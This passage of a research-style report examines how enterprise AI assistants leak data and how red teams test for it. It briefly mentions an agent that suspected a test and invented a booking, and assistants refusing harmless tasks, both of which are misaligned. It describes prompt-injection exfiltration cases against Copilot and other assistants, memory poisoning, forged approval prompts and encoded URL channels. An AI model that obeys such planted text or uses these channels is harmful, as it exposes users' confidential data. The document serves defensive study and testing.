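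Bing had already served as the relay in SearchLeak, which Microsoft patched before Cato reported any of the ReLeak flaws. Bing therefore carried data past the same kind of browser policy twice within a few months. Either the SearchLeak patch left Bing able to fetch outside addresses, or Cato found a new way to use that ability.

Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, but its researchers still concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Microsoft had added or repaired many safeguards in that time. However, Copilot had also gained new features, and two of the three attacks used features that create files or run code.

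### Comparing the repairs by layer

Microsoft rarely publishes exactly what it changed, so outsiders must infer most of it from the flaw and the separate patch dates. The researchers do identify the layer where each protection failed. The last column below lists the routes that would remain open even if that layer were fixed perfectly.

| Layer | What went wrong | Attacks | What a repair there would leave open |
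|---|---|---|---|
| Links into the assistant | Text in a link ran as the user's request | Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch | Hostile emails and web pages |
| Injection filter | Hostile emails passed as ordinary ones | EchoLeak, ReLeak | Prompts that arrive by link |
| Display of answers | Images or links escaped the cleaning step | EchoLeak, SearchLeak | Generated files, code and web requests |
| Services that fetch addresses | Permitted Microsoft services contacted outside servers | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak | Direct requests by the assistant or its code |
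| Code sandbox | Code could reach the internet | ReLeak | Images and generated files |
| Memory | A web page could store lasting instructions | CoSnitch | Theft within a single session |

Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. A theft needs all three, so removing any one prevents it.

Access to private data, exposure to content from outsiders, and routes by which data can leave are each hard to remove completely. An office assistant needs private data to be useful. Keeping outsiders' email out of Copilot's searches would have stopped EchoLeak and ReLeak, but staff could then no longer ask about messages from customers. The remaining option is to block the routes by which data can leave, which works only if the vendor finds every one.

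Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another researcher's work on both Copilot products, in which previews of web content provided an output channel that these five attacks did not use. The researcher also combined data theft with instructions stored in Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory. Microsoft has patched these flaws as well.

Some critics think vendors are wrong to fix one channel at a time. *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, an Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews, argues that vendors build complicated, improvised safeguards because they cannot fix the root cause, the model's inability to separate instructions from data. Copilot's record supports this diagnosis, since hostile text in an email could still control the assistant in 2026, more than a year after EchoLeak.

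Controls on output can still help. Most of the ones that failed had specific gaps, such as a cleaning step that ran too late or a permitted site that would contact any other site. A broader rule could cover several channels together. For example, Microsoft could refuse any request to an unapproved outside address if it came from a Copilot answer, a file Copilot had written or code it had run. Such requests are hard to recognise after they have passed through Bing or a document-processing program, because they then look like ordinary traffic from that service.

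Customers can do little about most of these layers, because Microsoft runs them. They can limit what the assistant can read, and Varonis recommends connecting only the accounts that people actively use. Otherwise they depend on how quickly the vendor fixes flaws. In the four cases with known dates, repairs took between about a month (the ReLeak sandbox) and eight months (CoSnitch) after the report, and customers did not know about the flaws during that time.

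### Similar flaws at other vendors

Other vendors besides Microsoft have this problem. The Hacker News describes GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that let attackers obtain corporate data by hiding instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. Calendar invitations are easy to exploit because many people accept them from outside their organisation and few would expect an assistant to read them.

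A flaw in ChatGPT called ZombieAgent shows how hard it can be to close an output channel. The attack used ChatGPT's connections to other applications and did not require the user to click anything. The attacker supplied a fixed list of web addresses, each standing for one character, and learned the data from the order in which ChatGPT visited them. A rule against writing private data into web addresses would not prevent this, because no single address contains private data.

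In CellShock, hidden instructions in an untrusted source could make Anthropic's Claude for Excel write a formula that sent data from the user's spreadsheet to an attacker. As with ReLeak's generated documents, the last step of the theft happened outside the chat, in other software.

Asking the user for permission does not fully solve the problem either. An attack called Lies-in-the-Loop forged the confirmation messages in the programming assistants Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat in VS Code, so that users approved malicious code. An approval step protects users only if it describes the action accurately, and here the attacker could influence the description.

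The Hacker News presents all four as research findings and mentions no victims. Its short descriptions omit how the vendors fixed them, so they add little to the comparison of fixes. The four cases still show that products built by different companies on different models combine private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

An assistant can also expose data held in other vendors' systems. Varonis reported a one-click flaw, which it calls RovoBlast, in the assistant made by Atlassian, a seller of project management software. That assistant can have access to Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack as well as Atlassian's own products, so a company may lose data from all of them through one link, even if it chose careful vendors.

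### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The case is very different from the Copilot flaws, because the attackers were criminals, the losses were real, and an AI tool was only one part of a long operation. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's initial report:

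- In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems downloaded a tampered installer while trying to set up an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had learned about his role and his colleagues.
- In September, the attackers posed as recruiters and persuaded a second employee to download a coding assignment that contained malware.
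- On October 20, they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' computers. On one, they found a permission to deploy software.
- On October 29, they used stolen credentials and that permission to run a program that launched the theft.

According to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026), the FBI blamed a North Korean group for the attack, and North Korea has rejected the claim. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

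People disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. The day after the theft, security analysts saw no sign of AI. One of them, Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi, said the problem was in the software that approves withdrawals. In The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), he explains that keeping a wallet's key secret hardly matters once attackers control software that is allowed to sign with it.

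Binance's report a few days later listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, alongside fake interviews, malware and an advanced way of authorising transactions. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the attackers exploited a flaw in the tool. But the company's quoted statement says only that the tooling was compromised, which could also mean that someone misused a tool that was working normally.

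Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the tool was new, and that the rest of the attack used familiar methods and needed no AI model. He concludes that companies have worried about what criminals can do with AI but neglected what criminals can do with the victim's own AI tools. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security draws a more traditional lesson in ITPro, stressing the need to keep systems and assets separate. He says he was astonished that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transaction.

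These views can be reconciled. The AI tool helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two others, so it may have been essential to that step. But control of those computers was worth $6.3 billion only because one of them had a powerful deployment permission and the wallet system accepted what the attackers deployed. With tighter permissions, the same misuse of the tool might have caused a much smaller loss.

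The public account does not establish how the attackers used the tool, which is the most important technical question. They may have injected instructions into it, used the employee's normal access to it, or found credentials stored inside it. The corresponding defences would be to isolate untrusted text, limit what the tool can do for an ordinary employee, or protect its credentials. Because the account does not confirm prompt injection, the theft is better evidence that an internal AI tool can extend the access of an attacker who has already broken into one computer.

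The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance rebuilt the affected wallet system, its internal AI tools and its access controls, replaced computers and withdrew credentials. Because the company changed so much at once, these repairs do not show how the attackers used the AI tool. Binance also plans independent reviews, which may show this.

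### How far published cases can be trusted as a sample

When researchers demonstrate a flaw and the vendor then patches it, that is good evidence that an attacker could have used hostile text to steal data. But it is a poor guide to how common such flaws are, because researchers publish the attempts that worked, and one success is enough for a report, however many attempts it took. Measuring how often models follow injected instructions requires controlled comparisons.

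The number of published flaws also depends on where researchers look. Two teams found all five main Copilot attacks, and both belong to companies that sell security products and benefit from publicity. Microsoft's products are an obvious target because so many organisations use them. A rival assistant with no published flaws may be safer, or may have received less scrutiny.

Severity scores reflect technical features of a flaw, such as whether an attacker can change data as well as read it. They do not measure how likely an attack is or what a particular company's documents are worth. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but it scored 6.5 on the standard ten-point scale, which The Next Web attributes to the need for a click. CoSnitch also needed a click and scored 8.8, even though it affected only the consumer product.

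Reports that nobody exploited a flaw also vary in how strong they are as evidence. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers and could check its own records, so its assurance about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than Cato's statement that it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Varonis says that a change to Copilot's memory produced no log entry that a customer's security software would flag. If so, a victim of CoSnitch would probably not have noticed, and the absence of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none.

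Public records are incomplete even for flaws that researchers have announced. Vendors and researchers register vulnerabilities in a catalogue called CVE, but only one of ReLeak's three entries had public details when Infosecurity Magazine covered it. Flaws that a vendor finds and fixes internally may never appear in the catalogue. It also doesn't list cases where an assistant shows an employee a salary spreadsheet that the whole company can open, because the assistant is working as designed.

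## Exposure through ordinary permissions, and how common incidents are

An assistant can disclose confidential data without an attacker, planted text or a software flaw. It usually searches with the permissions of the employee who asks, and those permissions often cover more than anyone intended. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) lists the usual causes: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing and counts it among the most common risks for companies that introduce Copilot.

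### How an HR file reaches the wrong employee

Suppose that in 2022 the HR department set up a shared site for a consultation on a new pension scheme and let the group "All staff" read it. The permission stayed in place after the consultation ended. This spring, another HR officer saved a spreadsheet of the sales team's salaries on the same site. The file inherited the site's permissions, so every employee could open it.

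For months, nobody outside HR opens the file because they don't know it exists. Then a saleswoman preparing for her annual review asks the company assistant for the senior sales pay range.

1. The application searches all the documents she may read.
2. The official pay policy scores 0.79 for relevance and the spreadsheet scores 0.83.
3. The permission check returns "permit" for both, and both enter the context.
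4. The model gives the official range and adds that two colleagues, whom it names, earn more than the upper limit.

Retrieval-time authorization worked here, but the access policy it enforced was wrong. An old link can have the same effect. If the saleswoman once opened a link to an HR folder while helping with recruitment, and nobody revoked the link, the assistant may be able to search that folder for her years later.

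Before the company had an assistant, the effort of finding the spreadsheet protected it. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, told John that companies' permission systems rely on this kind of effort to deter curious people, but agents do not get tired or frustrated. Ordinary workplace search had already made files easier to find, but an employee still had to think of looking for salaries. The assistant can come across them while answering a question about something else.

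### The Copilot fault that bypassed confidentiality labels

Companies can also put a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", on an email or file. A data loss prevention (DLP) rule can then keep Copilot from using items with that label, even for people who are allowed to open them. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

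In early 2026, Copilot Chat stopped applying these rules to emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Office365ITPros quotes Microsoft's service advisory, CW1226324, which attributes the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails in those folders. Other folders do not seem to have been affected. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items should have been easy to test because confidential messages regularly end up there.

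Customers reported the fault on January 21, and Microsoft issued the advisory on February 3. According to the technology news site The Stack, Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. On February 19, the fix had still not reached every affected customer, so the fault lasted at least four weeks for some. It may have started before January 21, because it is unclear whether a faulty update went out that day or customers only began complaining then. Microsoft later said it had deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide.

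The fault was less serious than a leak between employees. Microsoft told The Stack that Copilot had shown users emails they had written themselves, and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. A notice about the fault appeared on an NHS England support dashboard. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a BBC report in which the NHS said that the emails had stayed with their authors and that no patient data had leaked.

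Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact". That is true only in that the rules still existed, but Copilot was not following them. Such rules are useful even when the user wrote the email. If an HR officer asks Copilot to summarise her week for her team, the summary could include a line from the warning letter she sent to Daniel Reyes, and she might forward it without noticing.

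A label may also have no effect because nobody has connected it to a rule. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check what usage rights a label grants and whether a DLP rule covers Copilot, because the label's name shows neither. He warns that citations and file titles can still leak when the block is on. A title such as "Sales redundancies, March" would reveal sensitive information even if the file's contents stayed hidden.

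### Repairing permissions or monitoring agents

Microsoft advises companies to clean up their permissions and publishes a deployment plan for doing so. The main argument for starting with permissions is that fixing them prevents the disclosure. If the saleswoman cannot open the spreadsheet, a correct permission check keeps it out of her searches. The fix also protects the file from people who browse the site themselves and from every other assistant that searches with employees' own permissions.

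The drawback is the amount of work, since a large company may have millions of files and people share new ones every day. Office365ITPros recommends a faster measure called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. Hiding the pension site would have kept the salaries out of the answer the saleswoman received. However, employees could still open the file directly, and Copilot could no longer use the site's harmless pages to answer questions.

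In remarks published by People Matters, a human resources news site, Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole that companies cannot win. Agents act for users, work on users' computers and find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He advises companies to assume that agents will find sensitive data or misunderstand what a user wants, and to concentrate on detecting this and reacting quickly.

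The Copilot fault gives his argument some support. A company could have labelled every confidential email and written the right rule, and Copilot would still have ignored the rule. Customers were reporting the fault about two weeks before Microsoft issued its advisory.

Zenity sells monitoring for agents and raised $125 million in August 2026, so Bargury has a commercial interest in this advice. More fundamentally, detection usually comes too late to prevent the first disclosure. By the time an alert reaches the security team, the saleswoman has read her colleagues' salaries. Even if the team reacts quickly, it can only stop the file from reaching more people or interrupt an agent that is still sending data out. The monitoring software also has to recognise which answers are sensitive, and may depend on the same incomplete labels as the DLP rules.

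Bargury recommends several layers of defence, so the disagreement is mainly about where to spend limited time and money. That depends on where a company keeps its sensitive files. If most of them are on a few HR, legal and finance sites, it is better to repair those permissions first. Monitoring is more useful for stray copies in unexpected places, and administrators can use each alert to find another folder whose permissions need repair.

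### Incident reports and surveys

No one knows how often employees receive files they were never meant to see. Bargury told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to the wrong employees, but gave no number. These disclosures are hard to count because the software records each one as a permitted search, and the employee may have no reason to report the disclosure.

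Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations the Copilot fault affected, according to Knutsson in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*. Microsoft classed the fault as an advisory, which usually suggests a limited impact. Customers had 15 million paid Copilot seats at the time, but that figure shows only how widely companies used the product.

Incident databases collect press reports of such cases, and their totals depend on what they count as harm. *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) is an entry in a public incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to its AI-generated summary, the fault "led to privacy breaches", but Microsoft maintains that nobody saw anything they were not entitled to see. A researcher counting entries would record one incident whichever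 account is right, and would miss the saleswoman's spreadsheet unless the press had reported it.

Surveys by security vendors are weak evidence of how often data leaks. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a survey of security leaders by CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365. Two-thirds of the organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it could expose confidential data. This figure measures concern, which CoreView benefits from, and does not show how many of those organisations had suffered a leak.

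### Counting planted instructions

Planted instructions are easier to count than oversharing because researchers can search public text for them. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched half of a monthly archive of the web, and Google searched several editions of the same archive. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it.

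| Study | Sample | Method | Result | Researchers' employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, October 2025 | 3,963 known phrases, then manual checks | Instructions on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million | University of Louisiana and CISPA, a German research centre; one independent |
| Google | Archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each, November 2025 to February 2026 | Known phrases, then an AI model, then manual checks | Malicious cases rose by 32%; no total given | A developer of AI assistants |
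| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub issues, code proposals and comments, August 2025 to September 2026 | Hidden text, then two AI models, then manual checks | 2,281 findings, about 16 per million | Radware, a security vendor, and the Technion, an Israeli university |

Nakibly and Babo compare their rate with a web rate of about 13 per million pages. That web rate seems to be based on a count of individual instructions, including some that Khodayari and colleagues found through two other search services. The web rate is closer to 8 per million when counted by page.

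Few of these instructions were meant to steal data. Of the 15,387 that Khodayari and colleagues found, 8,894 were meant to disrupt automated readers, for example by telling them to return random numbers, and 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information, in nine cases the system prompt. On GitHub, about two-thirds of the findings were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and 43, or one per 3.3 million items, were attacks on someone else's agent.

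At 8 per million, an agent that reads 10,000 random web pages a day would encounter a page with an instruction about once every 12 days. This average is a poor guide to any particular company's risk because all 9,676 pages belonged to 285 hosts. Most agents would encounter fewer of these pages, and a few would encounter many more.

Attackers also choose their targets. More than half of the GitHub attacks were aimed at a project's own agents for sorting reports, reviewing code or running automated checks. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests that the attacker had studied how the project worked. In July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project that included a hidden comment containing instructions for the project's agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it. Outsiders write GitHub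 reports and the organisation's own agent reads them, as with the company assistant's support tickets.

The real totals are probably higher. Searching for known phrases misses new wording and most other languages, and the web archive leaves out pages behind a login. A website can also show an instruction only to AI agents. Nakibly and Babo tried a phrase search on a month of GitHub text, but 116 of its 123 candidates were false alarms, often discussions of prompt injection. So they searched for hidden text instead, which misses visible instructions.

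The evidence on trends is mixed. The 32 percent rise Google reported covers only three months, and without a total it could represent a few dozen cases or many thousands. Google saw few advanced attacks but expected their number and sophistication to grow. On GitHub, the rate of hidden instructions in new reports and code proposals rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million in four months. That count includes projects' notes to their own agents, which grew fivefold in that time, so the overall increase does not show that attacks became more common.

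Few of the collected instructions worked when researchers tried them on models. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different instructions. Closed commercial models obeyed in 0.6 percent of runs and small open models in 4.2 percent. In a separate test by Nakibly and Babo, one of five models, a small and fast one, carried out 19 percent of the 43 GitHub attacks.

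Across all 13 models, instructions worked in 3.9 percent of runs when the application had reduced the page to plain text, compared with 1.1 percent when the model received the HTML code. Part of this gap arose because the HTML was too long for some models, which then failed to answer. But reducing a page to plain text also removes the signs that an instruction was invisible, and RAG ingestion programs often reduce documents in the same way. Deleting the hidden text is much safer. When Nakibly and Babo removed hidden comments from the GitHub items, none of the attacks worked.

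### Email and the missing rates

Email is a more important channel for an office assistant, since both EchoLeak and ReLeak began with a message from outside, but there is much less field evidence. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), published by the email security vendor Sublime Security, reports that almost all the injections the company sees in real email try to get AI security filters to classify a message as harmless. A practitioner interviewed by IT Brew had seen a few dozen unique emails in one week with innocuous hidden text, also meant to fool filters, but had not seen it work.

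Neither source gives the number of emails examined, so no rate can be calculated. Such observations could also miss attacks on assistants, because filters can overlook emails like the one in EchoLeak.

To estimate how often attackers steal data, a company would need a reliable count of planted instructions. It would also need to know how often its assistant retrieves them, how often the model follows them, and how often the data then reaches the attacker. These last three rates are unknown for assistants in everyday use. Oversharing is easier to measure internally if the company's logs record which files each answer used. The company could count the answers that drew on a sensitive file the employee had never opened, and have someone check whether that employee was meant to have access.

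## How a red team designs tests of data introduced at run time

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before anyone else does. Published attacks and benchmark scores can give the team ideas, but they were produced with other organisations' documents, permissions and tools, so a company has to test its own assistant to find out how exposed it is.

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that works on software security, covers four areas: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and behaviour at run time. OWASP advises teams to agree in advance which systems they will test, which methods they may use and what is off limits. Within those limits, the team must work out for itself where the company's data comes from and where it can go.

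### Mapping the data

The team starts by listing each source the assistant can read, who can write to it, and whose permissions the assistant uses to read it. Part of the list for the company assistant might look like this.

| Source | Who can write to it | Whose permissions the assistant uses |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Any customer | The employee who asks |
| Mailboxes | Anyone who knows the address | The employee who asks |
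| Job applications | Any applicant | The employee who asks |
| Company wiki | All staff | The employee who asks |
| HR files | HR staff | The HR manager who connected the tool |
| Saved notes | The assistant, from anything it has read | None, because every session loads them |

The red team can see problems in the last two rows before running a test. Every employee searches the HR files with the manager's permissions, and text from a customer's ticket can end up in a note that affects other people's sessions.

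The team also lists every output channel: answers, citations, links, images, outgoing messages, generated files, web requests, saved notes and logs. The list should include the raw response the server sends to the chat program, which may contain whole retrieved passages that the chat window doesn't display.

Microsoft's red team works in the opposite direction. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from a possible harm and tracing the paths that could lead to it. If the harm is that salary data reaches an outsider, each path needs the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: access to the salary files, text from the outsider and a way to send the data out. This is a good way to decide what to test first, but the full map is still worth making because it includes sources that nobody had thought of as dangerous.

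### Building a test copy

Next, the team builds a copy of the assistant with the same model, software, filters and settings, but with invented documents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar setup that the Singapore and South Korean AI safety institutes built for 12 ordinary office, customer service and personal tasks. Most of their tools ran on local servers that behaved like the real services but held invented data. Slack was too hard to reproduce, so they connected the agent to a real workspace, where actual users could see whatever it posted. A company that does the same should use a workspace with only testers in it.

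Permissions are easy to get wrong in a test copy. If the team creates new folders, they would not include, for example, a pension site that HR opened to all staff in 2022, so no test could find a salary spreadsheet stored there. The team can avoid this by copying the real folders and access rules and replacing only the contents of the files.

The red team puts a seeded secret in each invented document, a unique, harmless string that a program can search for. The sales team's salary file might contain the reference "MK-48213-TERN", and a warning letter a different one. If a string turns up in the wrong place, the team knows which document it came from. The strings should be random so that the model can't predict them or reproduce them from its training data.

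A search for exact strings misses facts that the assistant repeats in other words. The red team therefore also needs to put an invented fact, such as an unusual salary, in each document and check the assistant's answers for it. Baek and colleagues had a language model do much of this checking by answering specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software). People then reviewed a tenth of the runs.

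Some of the secrets should look ordinary. Baek and colleagues found that agents were generally good at recognising passwords and API keys, but sometimes disclosed information whose sensitivity depended on context, such as customer details in a public help article. A test that uses only fake passwords could therefore make an assistant look more careful than it is.

The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In a flight-booking task, one agent could not open the booking site, concluded that it was in a test environment and invented a reservation. This was rare, but it is a good reason to avoid names that could reveal the test, such as "redteam" for a mailbox or "canary" for a file.

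Finally, the team creates several user accounts that sign in through the normal login system. For the company assistant, these could belong to a contractor, a sales employee, a support manager and an HR officer.

### Plain questions from every identity

In the simplest tests, each test user asks ordinary questions about each class of document, and the team compares the result with what that user should be able to read.

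| Document class | Contractor | Sales employee | Support manager | HR officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support tickets | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer contracts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Other people's warning letters | No | No | No | Yes |
| Salary files | No | No | No | Yes |
| Other people's mail | No | No | No | No |

The people responsible for the documents should fill in this table from company policy. If the team copied it from the current folder settings, the pension site's mistaken permission would count as correct.

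Ten phrasings for each of the 24 pairs make 240 questions. The phrasings could include a direct request, a question about a named colleague, a vague question on the same topic and a question in another language. In this table, 15 pairs are forbidden and 9 are allowed, so the assistant should find nothing for 150 questions and properly answer the other 90. The allowed questions are needed because an assistant whose search was broken would pass all 150 of the others. Arceo and Narsing likewise ran 300 permitted questions in each configuration.

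When a test asks for data the user is not allowed to see, the system passes only if none of that data enters the model's context. A refusal is not enough, because the context may still have included, for example, a salary file that the model could reveal in another response.

These questions do not cover cases where an employee is allowed to read something but the recipient of her message is not, so the team also needs a few ordinary tasks that test this. In one of Baek and colleagues' scenarios, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and email all five attendees a summary of the previous one. Only the three internal attendees were allowed to see one item in the notes, a reminder to consider suing the other company. The judge checked the text and attachments of the emails the agent sent.

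### Revoked permissions and deleted files

A system can pass every plain question on Monday and still leak on Tuesday, after someone's permissions change. The team can test this with one contract and one test user:

1. The sales employee asks about the contract and receives its seeded secret, which confirms that the test works.
2. An administrator withdraws her access at 10:00.
3. A program repeats her question at regular intervals, both in new conversations and in one that was already open. It also checks the index, the cache (temporary copies that speed up later answers) and the saved notes.
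4. The program records when the secret disappears from each place.

The index might stop returning the contract at 10:15, when the next permission update runs, while a cached answer stays available until 11:00 and a saved note remains until someone deletes it. The team should report when each of the three stops being available, because each requires a different fix.

Asking the question repeatedly can distort the result, because each answer may refresh the cache or create another note. Using a separate test user and document for each time point is safer.

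The team then repeats the test with a deleted file, an expired sharing link and an employee who has moved to another department. After a deletion, the team should also check the index files on disk for leftover embeddings.

Existing experiments are little help in designing these tests. Arceo and Narsing assume that a document's ownership label never changes after ingestion, so their zero leak rate does not cover revoked access. OWASP tells teams to test how RAG systems handle permissions on confidential documents, but only in one line of a list of techniques that it says are not full methodologies.

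### Marker instructions in outside content

The data map shows where outsiders can write. In each of those places, the team plants a marker instruction with a harmless, easily detected effect. A support ticket might contain an ordinary complaint and a line telling the assistant to add an unusual word to its summary. If the word appears, the assistant has followed an instruction that an outsider could have written. The team can then try planting instructions to send a seeded secret to an address the team controls.

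The tester should submit the ticket through the web form that customers use. Writing it straight into the knowledge base would skip the ingestion program, which can change or remove hidden text. A second ticket with the same complaint but no instruction serves as a control, because the assistant might send messages or use odd words even without the instruction.

The people who ask the assistant questions should not have seen the planted text, or they may unconsciously word their questions to match it. Research has largely neglected this problem. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack studies targeted questions or records the attacker did not know in advance, but only one of 15 evaluation studies focused on such attacks.

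Simple attacks are a good place to start. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that handwritten prompts often worked as well as computer-optimised attacks, and sometimes better. Computer-optimised strings can also stop working when retrieved documents surround them. After the first round, testers should study which instructions the assistant ignored and rewrite them, as an adaptive attacker would.

The team also needs to record whether the assistant finished the employee's task. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed if it followed a planted instruction even partly or if it refused the user's harmless request. A company should count these two kinds of failure separately. An assistant that refuses to summarise any batch containing a suspicious ticket protects the salary data, but one customer could stop the support team from using it by submitting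 such a ticket.

### Every output channel

For each channel on its list, the team gets the assistant to handle a document with a seeded secret and then searches that channel for the string. The search has to cover the following places, even when the answer itself looks harmless:

- **Citations.** These show file titles, so some titles should contain a seeded secret too.
- **Links and images.** A web address can carry the secret, so the team needs a server of its own to receive such requests.
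- **Generated files.** As with Copilot, these can trigger web requests after the conversation has ended, so the server should keep listening for some time.
- **Raw interface responses.** A tester can read these with the developer tools in an ordinary browser.
- **Logs.** A log that contains salaries is a leak if engineers outside HR can open it.

The team can test many of these channels without having to make the model produce harmful output. OWASP notes that handwritten inputs may be a more efficient way to test a content filter than trying to get harmful text from a model. Similarly, a tester could temporarily replace the model with a short program that always outputs an image address pointing to the team's server and containing a seeded secret. If the server receives a request for that address, the application's output controls have failed, and they would fail with any model that produced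 the same text.

This part of the test also covers ordinary software faults. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video application that processes files with an outdated component. An attacker could upload a specially made video and possibly reach internal resources without manipulating a model. The company assistant could have a similar flaw in the program that converts CVs to text.

### Several turns and several sessions

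Most of the tests so far use a single request in a fresh conversation, but some attacks take longer. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of attacks on deployed agents, describes data that enters early in a session and influences later decisions without any single step looking suspicious. Microsoft's testers also frequently poisoned an agent's memory with planted instructions, and one successful injection was enough to do so.

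A basic memory test for the company assistant takes three sessions:

1. The support manager asks for a summary of a ticket that tells the assistant to remember a false rule, such as sending copies of all contracts to a test address.
2. The next day, the same manager asks for something unrelated to the ticket.
3. The sales employee, who has never seen the ticket, asks the assistant to send a contract to a customer.

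If the rule takes effect in the second session, the memory has kept a stranger's instruction. If it takes effect in the third, the memory has also passed it from one user to another. The team must not reset the assistant between these sessions, but should reset it between unrelated tests.

An attacker can also use a long conversation to get around human approval, the safeguard Microsoft's testers bypassed most consistently. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split an action into small steps that each seemed harmless. The red team could have an employee approve routine actions for an hour, then add a harmful one and see whether she notices. She should not know when it will come.

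A second language model can play the employee in long tests, as in Baek and colleagues' experiments, but it needs supervision. The simulated employees sometimes invented facts or approvals, or started acting as the assistant. They invented less when given more background information.

### How large the plan becomes

The number of runs is the product of the choices in each test. For the plain questions and the marker instructions, the calculation could be:

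4 identities × 6 document classes × 10 phrasings = 240 questions

3 writable sources × 4 channels × 5 goals × 20 attempts = 1,200 runs

The three sources are tickets, email and job applications. The four channels are outgoing messages, image addresses, generated files and web requests. Each of the five goals is to obtain a secret planted in a different place: a salary file, a warning letter, the user's mail, an earlier turn of the conversation and the system prompt. The system prompt is included because many of the most damaging attacks by Microsoft's testers depended on first learning how the system worked, often just by asking it.

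This makes 60 combinations. Each gets 20 attempts, for example four wordings tried five times each, because results vary both between wordings and between runs.

All 1,200 runs use the HR officer's account, since she can read both the tickets and the salaries. Repeating them for all four identities would take 4,800 runs. The red team might do better to drop impossible combinations, such as web requests from an assistant with no web access, and test the most harmful ones more times.

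Running time limits how many tests a red team can do. In Baek and colleagues' tests, runs took an average of 28 seconds to about 13 minutes, depending on the task, the model and the test software. At two minutes each, 1,200 runs would take 40 hours one after another. The team can run them in parallel if each run has its own copy of the memory. For comparison, each of the two institutes did 360 runs, repeating 12 tasks ten times with each of three models.

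The total of 1,440 covers only two of the five kinds of test. The other three, which cover revoked access, output channels and several sessions, need fewer repetitions where ordinary software determines the result, but they take more work to set up.

### Finding the stage that failed

Suppose the sales employee asks for a colleague's salary and the assistant says it cannot help. The permission check may still have failed and let the salary file into the context, which the chat window would not show. In that case, only the model's refusal kept the figure from her, and a different question or the next version of the model might reveal it.

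To distinguish these cases, the team has to log each stage: the user's identity, the passages the search returned, the permission decisions, the full context, the model's output, every tool call and its result, and all outgoing traffic. OWASP recommends tamper-proof logs of prompts at every stage, including before and during retrieval. If the team plants secrets in the documents, a program can search the logs to find which stages each secret reached.

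| Where the secret appears | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| In the search results but not in the context | The search fetched a forbidden passage, and a later filter removed it |
| In the context of a user who may not read it, but not in the answer | The permission check failed, and the model did not repeat the secret |
| In a permitted user's context and in a message to someone who may not read it | The model included the wrong content, and the application let the message go |
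| In the answer but not in the logged context | The secret came from a cache or some other route that the team did not log |
| In outgoing traffic but not in the answer | A tool call, a generated file or a background service sent it |

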